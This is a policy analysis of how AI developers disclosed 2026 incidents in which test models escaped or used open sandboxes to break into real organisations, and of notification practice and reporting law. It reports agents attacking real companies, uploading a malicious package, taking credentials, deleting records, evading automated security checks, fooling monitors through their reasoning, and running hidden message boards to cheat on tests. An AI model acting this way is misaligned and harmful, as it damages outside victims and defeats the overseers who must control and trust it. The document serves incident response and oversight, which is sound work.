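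Before OpenAI disclosed the incident, anyone could see the GitHub entry, but outsiders could not tell that an unreleased model had escaped a sandbox to post it. Other developers running long tests would have had good reason to check their own sandboxes if they had known. Judging by the date of the model's return, OpenAI had probably paused it by the end of June, so the company already had one example of a persistent model escaping a test at about the time its on-call staff let ExploitGym continue. OpenAI could have warned others with a few sentences when it paused the model, then published the full analysis when it was ready.

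### Anthropic's search of its past tests

Anthropic confirms in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted it to look for similar cases. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April.

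The three incidents involved six runs and three models. All happened in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cyber evaluations.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
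- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

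The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without the search. A company that waits for a complaint will miss incidents like these. In early August, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cyber evaluation (MacRumors, 2026).

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring of its internal coding agents but had left a gap in its monitoring of evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

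The July search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. One transcript from January 2026 showed an early Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems, which brought the total to four incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic was right to publish the first three before the wider search, but a count from a one-day search should come with a clear warning that it may rise.

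### Two explanations for similar incidents

In July, Anthropic stressed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude's instructions had said there was no internet access. Anthropic therefore thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped.

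The open connection explains how Claude got out, but not why it kept attacking when the targets looked real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model usually acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's good behaviour also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic admitted that its July post had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

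The September account also made one incident look worse by reporting that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. The July post had not mentioned the deletion.

Anthropic's case still differs from OpenAI's in important ways. Each Claude agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. But in both cases, models looked for test answers in other people's systems while nobody was watching. A victim's losses are the same whether the model broke out of its sandbox or someone left the sandbox open, so a company's decision to disclose should not depend on the cause. An early statement can report what the model reached and call the explanation provisional.

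Anthropic's reruns also exposed a weakness in the first step of the procedure. One of the company's existing monitors, tested on the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed, so a company should run some monitors that receive only a model's actions.

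### How low to set the threshold

The main argument for a low disclosure threshold is that small events can reveal a fault before it does damage. The agents' notes to one another in May harmed nobody, but they were the best warning OpenAI had. A low threshold also makes it harder for a company to convince itself that it needn't report an incident.

The argument for a high threshold is that minor misbehaviour is very common, so readers would struggle to find the serious cases if companies announced every one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating in its own evaluations. Even paid reviewers can make mistakes when there are many flags. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed genuine faults in training environments as false alarms.

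Companies can avoid much of this conflict by using a low threshold for keeping records and a higher one for public statements. According to The Decoder, METR has made a similar proposal, in which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Notification needs a separate, low threshold, because the owner of an affected system may know of harm that the developer cannot see. The law sets further thresholds.

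The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes Anthropic's case as realised harm, while its *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes a warning about future models as a hazard. A company needs finer grades, because a near miss deserves more attention than a forecast. The following scale is one way to grade cases.

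| Grade | Example from 2026 | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeds its task inside the company | An OpenAI model connected to other machines without good reason | Log it and include it in a regular public summary |
| Near miss: a barrier fails, but nothing outside is affected | Claude models used faults in their sandboxes without compromising outside systems | Pause, investigate, and publish the fault once it is fixed |
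| The model acts on an outside system with little apparent harm | The GitHub entry; the German wiki | Notify the owner and publish a short notice |
| The model breaks into an outside system or takes data | Hugging Face; Anthropic's four incidents | Notify immediately, publish promptly and investigate in full |

A near miss should move up a grade if it shows a new kind of behaviour, recurs after a repair or involves software that other companies use. The scanning on 27 June would have qualified because it followed the internet access in May. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists whether harm must have occurred as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system, so a company should decide this in advance.

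The German wiki shows why the third grade is needed. OpenAI said the episode resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Constantin agrees that there is a gap, because misalignment without a security breach or measurable harm does not fit the European reporting categories either. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents with read-only permission filled a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had crossed a boundary and changed someone else's property. The wiki's owner could not have learned what had happened to the site from earlier publications describing a general tendency. OpenAI drew the same distinction in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, saying it was "past time" for standards on sharing incidents and "not just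 misalignment properties of our models".

### The incidents that never become cases

METR's collection contains 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and it gives some idea of how much of this behaviour is hidden. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

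Only 24 of the 44 incidents came from public documents, while 18 came from METR's own evaluations and two were shared anonymously by companies in its early 2026 assessment. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The collection is also a selection of the more interesting cases, so it does not measure how often agents misbehave.

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably has more to do with how much Anthropic documents than with how badly its models behave. Most of the public examples were therefore details in long documents about particular models, which few people outside the field would recognise as incident reports. When an internal-only model causes a near miss, there may be no system card in which to record it, and the public will hear of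 it only if the company reports on such models separately.

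## Telling the organisations that were affected

Hugging Face noticed when an AI agent broke into its systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic had got in touch with by the end of July had noticed nothing. Whether or not an organisation notices, the developer has facts it needs, such as what the model copied and whether the model still has access. The developer can share these privately, so most objections to public disclosure don't apply.

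### Whom to tell, and in what order

The organisation whose systems the model entered should hear first, because it may have to remove an intruder that still has access. It also has to warn its customers, sometimes under data-breach law, and it can't do that properly until it knows whose data the model reached.

The developer should next notify the owners of any accounts or credentials that the model found. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them where other agents could use them. Credentials like these need to be replaced even if no agent used them, because anyone else could have found them in the dataset. The agents also took dozens of keys to other companies' services from Hugging Face's own systems. The developer should give Hugging Face a full list of these keys so that it can replace them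 and ask those companies to check for misuse.

A hosting company and its customer need separate notices. In July, for example, the agents broke into a Modal customer's application but not into Modal's own platform. An AI developer may know the application's address but not who runs it, and the host can usually find out. But a host that has concluded that its own platform is secure may see no reason to do more, so the AI developer should ask it to confirm that the customer has received the notice.

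If the model exploited a flaw in a software product, the product's maker can do little for the current victim but can protect everyone else who uses the product. The notice to the maker has to stay confidential until a fix exists.

One team can send all of these on the same day. The order matters mainly when staff have time for only one call, which should go to whichever organisation might still have an intruder.

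### What the notice should contain

The recipient's security staff will want to start work as soon as they read the notice, so it should include:

- the times of the first and last known access, with the time zone, so that staff know which logs to save and search;
- the accounts, internet addresses and server names that the model used, which staff can look for in those logs;
- the data that the model read, copied, changed or deleted, and where any copies are now;
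- the credentials that the recipient needs to replace;
- whether the activity has stopped, and how the developer knows;
- a named person to call at any hour, and the date of any public statement that the developer is planning.

Developers can easily forget to tell an affected organisation where copies of its data ended up. OpenAI's agents put some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets on Hugging Face's own site, where anyone could have downloaded it until it was taken down.

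The notice should also state whether the model is unreleased, but the recipient does not need to know the model's name or how the developer trained it.

Few developers will know all of this on the first day. They should send what they have, mark what is still uncertain and correct it as the investigation goes on.

### OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face

The July dates show how much of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the break-in and how much from its not passing on what it knew.

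| Date | Event | Days since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 13 July | The compromise ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | 6 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents | 8 |
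| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company; the two link their investigations | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models publicly | 10 |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began. For the first eight days, OpenAI did not know that anything was wrong, and it then took about a day to connect its alert with Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the credentials. Nearly all of the delay was in detecting the break-in, so better monitoring would have shortened it, while a faster notification procedure would hardly have helped.

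OpenAI made that first contact before it knew that its agents were responsible. It had found the credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account, and it wanted Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder in its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Because OpenAI got in touch before it was sure, the two companies could combine their evidence.

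OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July. If they had exchanged lists of suspicious accounts and server names then, they might have found the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already come across OpenAI's server name.

OpenAI later said that it had investigated immediately and disclosed the incident the following day, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The disclosure came one day after OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, two days after the alert and ten days after the break-in. A company that describes its response as fast should state which event it is counting from.

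### The accounts that came to light later

Readers of OpenAI's statement of 21 July would have concluded that the company's agents had reached only its own research systems and Hugging Face. OpenAI called its findings preliminary but did not mention that other organisations might be affected.

A week later, OpenAI disclosed the four accounts on other services that the models had entered with exposed credentials, along with a few more accounts from other tests. The models had used one of the four to relay traffic and stage attacks, had used another to store data, and had only read from the other two. In the technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described a relay application on Modal and a storage account at "Organization 1". These are probably the first two accounts on the July list, although OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

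The agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application on 9 July and began to use the storage account that evening. The public learned of such accounts 19 days later, and of Modal's involvement after 48 days. OpenAI did not say in its report when it told Modal, Modal's customer, Organization 1 or the owner of the storage account. It was removing the agents' files from the storage account by about 20 July, and on 28 July it promised to "continue to notify service owners directly", so it had presumably sent some notices by then and still had others to send. Modal knew by 26 August, when OpenAI quoted Modal's reply.

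That promise covers the companies that run the services. The people whose accounts the agents had used were the ones who needed to change their credentials, but the promise leaves open whether anyone told them. OpenAI could have clarified this without naming anybody by publishing the date of each notice beside a label such as "Organization 1".

OpenAI was right to publish on 21 July without waiting for a full list of victims. But it could have added that it was still checking whether its models had reached other organisations. That would have given anyone running a similar service a reason to look through their logs that week.

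### Giving a software maker time to repair a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software has to warn its users without alerting attackers. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it.

OpenAI has had a written policy on telling makers about flaws in their products since June 2025. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company said it expected this practice to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff prefer to email the maker's security address or report the flaw privately through GitHub, and by default they avoid public bug trackers. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the product itself. OpenAI may in some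 circumstances share the information, without the maker's consent, with third parties that have a role in receiving such reports.

OpenAI's notices to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, broadly followed this pattern. OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July, ten days after its agents first used it and one day after responders opened a security incident. On 8 July, agents got past the rebuilt server through a different flaw, which OpenAI had also reported by 21 July. That day, OpenAI told the public only that the models had exploited a flaw in third-party software. It named Artifactory on 28 July. The technical report in August described several flaws in detail, and by then OpenAI had worked with JFrog to reproduce them and test the fixes.

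JFrog could have heard about the flaw in Artifactory earlier. Agents used it to reach the internet on 26 May, 41 days before OpenAI's first report.

Keeping a flaw secret is bad for other users of the product. Between 21 and 28 July, companies that ran their own Artifactory servers could not tell from OpenAI's statement that they should check them. But attackers did not know where to look either, and a week's delay was a small drawback compared with that protection.

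The maker's need for time is no reason to delay notifying a victim. Hugging Face could replace its credentials without knowing how the agents had left OpenAI's network. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face everything that happened on Hugging Face's servers, including the flaws in Hugging Face's software, and share the Artifactory flaws only with JFrog.

### The email to Services Australia

OpenAI's July notices are the least documented of those it sent. The best-documented notice, which went badly, concerned an internal-only model that had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and it discovered the entry when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs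 what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a government minister released in November.

The model got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. During those 29 days, it published its long technical report on Hugging Face. The first delay is easier to excuse than the second, because a quiet intrusion is hard to find among billions of runs.

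OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give each agency a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days confirming that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

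Services Australia was responsible for part of that delay, but OpenAI had made it likely. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to the kind of address that its disclosure policy recommends for reporting flaws. That is reasonable when a researcher has noticed a flaw in someone's software, but OpenAI's own model had already used this one to run instructions on a government server. The agency's head of cyber security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and staff tested whether it was real. The agency would probably have responded differently to a phone call that began "our model entered your server in June".

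OpenAI's leadership had other ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it.

The email's content was better than its delivery. OpenAI identified the affected page and report, explained that the model had not needed an account or password, and mentioned a small test file the model had created on the server. It also said it had found no sign of continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

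The notice also said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI, in its public account of 28 September, said the model had retrieved credentials. This was perhaps the most important point in the notice for the people running the server, because it determined whether they had to replace any credentials. Unless OpenAI had corrected the mistake privately before then, the agency had the wrong information for 18 days. A developer that finds such an error should phone the recipient at once instead of leaving the correction for its next public post.

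The released messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI could have prevented this worry by giving its planned publication date in the first email.

Models had reached three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the activity at the Institute had fallen below its disclosure thresholds because the statistics its agents retrieved appeared to be public. But it also said agents had tried and failed to bypass the Institute's access controls. The Institute would want to know about those attempts because it can check whether they really failed, which OpenAI can't confirm from its side alone.

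It is still uncertain how much of the Medicare access was a break-in. The Record, a cyber security news site, examined old versions of the portal and found that the portal's own code sent guests' queries to a server that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the episode was a hack. The Record published this before OpenAI said that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials, which sounds much more like a hack. In any case, a server's owner can judge better than OpenAI what it meant to leave open, which is another reason to ask the owner early.

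### The German wiki

The agents began using DseWiki in May, and its moderator knew by June that something was wrong. When the moderator began deleting the agents' pages, the agents created backups and told one another where to find them. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose a name like that.

It is harder to establish when OpenAI knew. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that company officials had learned of the episode weeks before. The researchers who discovered the edits also found visits to the wiki from OpenAI. According to Nolan, the agents stopped abruptly after such visits. The agents had been active for about two months, so this would mean someone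 at OpenAI knew by about July. But Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by employees after the episode, which would fit a later discovery equally well.

In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the episode but did not say when it had learned of it. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company also did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

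The public learned of the agents on 4 September. Five days later, the people responsible for DseWiki had apparently still not heard from OpenAI. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He said that the company had not been in touch, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Reuters could not reach DseWiki's operator, so OpenAI may have written to the operator without Leitner knowing. When Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners, OpenAI did not answer directly. Leitner said that the operator had spent hours cleaning up.

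OpenAI explained its silence by saying it had treated Hugging Face as a security incident, because the agents had harmed the security of OpenAI and others, and the wiki as a case of misalignment. This classification probably determined whether anyone told the wiki's owner. Security teams have a routine for contacting victims, whereas researchers who study misalignment usually publish their findings in a paper or system card and have no particular person to notify. A developer can avoid overlooking affected owners by asking, in every misalignment case, whether the model touched something that belongs to somebody else.

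Some of the press coverage went further than the evidence. The full headline of *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) adds that OpenAI hid the episode because its model "did the exact same thing" in the Hugging Face attack. The claim that OpenAI hid the episode for weeks is largely sound. OpenAI admits that it did not disclose the episode publicly, and the Reuters sources support "for weeks", although OpenAI had told the European Commission at some point before 7 September.

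The rest of the headline is weaker. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept quiet while its executives were dealing with the Hugging Face fallout, but that timing does not establish a motive. The agents also behaved differently in the two cases. Those on the wiki had permission to browse the web but broke a rule against posting, while those in July escaped from a sandbox and took control of another company's servers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the researchers believe these were separate groups of agents. The real similarity is that agents in both groups set up message boards to help one another cheat on tests.

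### Owners who are hard to find

Once the wiki became public, other people looked for the same agents. By 9 September, one investigator had counted 18 more sites, and the researchers who found DseWiki had counted 23. The sites included the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. Reuters wrote to the owners of several of these obscure sites and none replied, so OpenAI might have had trouble reaching them too.

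Some of the people affected don't own a site. Agents wrote their queries to an FBI crime database into a public log at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, along with the access key of someone who had nothing to do with the agents. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database, but the owner of the key still needed a new one, and the university needed to clean its log.

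Large organisations can investigate for themselves if nobody tells them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, did so after reading about the other cases (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It found that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia, and had tried and failed to use the foundation's note-taking tool to fetch data from other sites. They had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia found no sign that they had stolen information. It complained about the effort the search took and pointed out that smaller organisations often lack the resources for one. OpenAI had the agents' records and could have done much of this work with less effort.

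Anthropic had the same difficulty in July, on a smaller scale. It took up to three months to detect the incidents, then reached two of the three organisations within six days of identifying them. It announced the incidents without waiting for the third to respond, which was sensible because an organisation that can't be reached privately may still read the news.

The owners of the fifteen systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package are harder to notify, because a developer that knows only the systems' internet addresses may not be able to identify them. It can ask the library's operator and the internet providers to pass on a warning. If that fails, it can publish the package's name and the hour when it was available, so that owners can check for themselves. For obscure wikis, a developer can likewise try the hosting company first and then publish a list of the affected pages.

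### A deadline for private notices

OpenAI's September 2026 framework sets deadlines for publishing its findings. Fried and Sabin report that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

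A company can reasonably delay publishing such cases while a victim is still repairing its systems or a software maker is still working on a flaw. But people outside the company are also most likely to need a private notice in these cases, so that notice should have its own, much shorter deadline. One day would be reasonable, counted from when staff first find evidence that a model got past another organisation's controls, used someone else's credentials or wrote where it had no permission to.

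A developer running billions of tests could send out many trivial or mistaken warnings. Limiting the rule to those three kinds of behaviour would reduce their number by excluding ordinary visits to public websites, and the developer could combine minor cases into one message for each owner. Some false alarms would remain, but checking them would take the recipient a few hours, whereas Services Australia lost four weeks in which it could have been repairing its portal. OpenAI met a one-day deadline with Hugging Face on 20 July, when it knew far less than it knew about Medicare in August.

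## Reporting to the authorities under AI law

A developer that has warned the owners of affected systems may also have to report the incident to a regulator. The three most relevant AI laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's law covers models that a company has never released, but it defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in may not count. The European rules cover break-ins of that kind, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that was never on sale. New York's law is not yet in force.

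### California covers unreleased models but few incidents

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model does not have to be released to meet this definition. The total also includes the computing used for any earlier model that the new one builds on, so an internal-only model adapted from a large existing one counts that model's computing as well as its own. A model stronger than Sol probably passes the threshold, but outsiders can't confirm that IM1 does because OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used.

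The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

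The law treats a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

The agents in July did both of those things, but they injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", so lawyers could dispute whether evading an automated check counts as one. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply,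 because ExploitGym was designed to bring out attacks on software, not deception of the company running the test.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to settle. OpenAI could argue that agents hunting for test answers were never close to causing a billion-dollar disaster. A regulator could reply that the agents coordinated against the rules, escaped a sandbox and took administrator control of servers at two companies, and that a model would need the same abilities to cause such a disaster. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could defend its reading of the clause.

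Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is clearly right about the German wiki. He is probably also right about Anthropic's break-ins, because Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. A developer therefore does not have to tell California that its model broke into several companies if the model did so openly and nobody was hurt.

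When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In a short report, the developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it plainly and says whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it has little reason to wait for a full investigation. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face, or the researchers who found the wiki edits, could have used the same channel.

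The public does not see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised annual summary. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The current reporting section of California's code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has the same deadlines as the law passed in 2025. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer. The required review does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that caused the difficulty in July.

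### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 also requires reports when no incident has occurred. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. This is close to the 90-day reporting that Charnock and colleagues propose, except that the public gets no version of the summaries.

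These summaries are the only regular reports on internal-only models that any of the three laws clearly requires. The developer decides how to assess the risk and what to include. A summary covering late May would have mentioned the agents' unauthorised internet access only if someone at OpenAI had treated it as evidence of catastrophic risk, and the staff who saw it did not even treat it as an incident.

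The state can also hold a large developer to its own safety framework, which the law requires the developer to publish and follow. The framework must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Breaking the framework carries the same penalty as failing to report. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including public statements about an unreleased model, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

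The Midas Project tried this route in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". Loosely worded frameworks are harder to enforce, so this route works best against developers that made precise commitments.

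SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The OpenAI employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki would have struggled to use this protection, because a wiki full of agents' messages is not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might still have protected them.

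### New York's 72 hours

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposed no duty in July 2026.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including on critical safety incidents, so it should cover unreleased models but not most break-ins. It applies to large developers and to models developed or operated in New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its exemption for academic research would not help a commercial developer testing its own model.

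The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. An event could qualify even if nobody was injured and the model deceived no one. The July break-in would have fitted that definition much better. New York then moved closer to California's definition, which spared companies from working with two definitions but was less useful than the original.

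New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. That can make New York's deadline later than California's. OpenAI had documented the Medicare portal incident by 12 August but kept investigating for 29 days before it wrote to the agency. If an incident like that qualified under both laws, and the company made its determination only at the end of those 29 days, the New York report would be due by 13 September. California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, if documenting the incident counts as discovering it. A company can avoid this problem by setting a deadline for its determination.

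The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state Attorney General can enforce the law, but people harmed by an incident cannot sue under it. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final law cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

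### Europe's duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has published a template for the report and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

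The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This is wider than California's definition because serious harm to property is enough, with no $1 billion minimum. The Act's definition was not written with break-ins in mind, so it is unclear whether copying five datasets and some source code would count as serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

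The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they will comply with the Act, fills much of this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even if it has not finished its investigation or determined how serious the harm was.

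The Commission can fine a company that fails to report up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it incomplete information. The reports are not public. The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Before then, the office could only engage with companies informally.

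Article 55 is not limited to incidents in which a model deceived its developer, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is plainly a cybersecurity breach. Whether Europe could have required a report depends on which model was involved. The Next Web argues that the duties in Article 55 begin only once a company places a model on the market, which roughly means making it available in the EU for the first time. OpenAI never placed IM1 on the market.

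### The deadlines for an incident discovered on 20 July

OpenAI linked its tests to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. Counting from that day gives these dates.

| Rule | Report due | Why the duty may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 21 July | The break-in put nobody in physical danger |
| RAISE Act | 23 July | The law takes effect in 2027, and the clock starts only when the company decides that the incident qualifies |
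| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 25 July | OpenAI never released the main model, and the break-in happened during a test |
| SB 53, ordinary report | 4 August | Nobody suffered injury, and the deception clause is open to argument |
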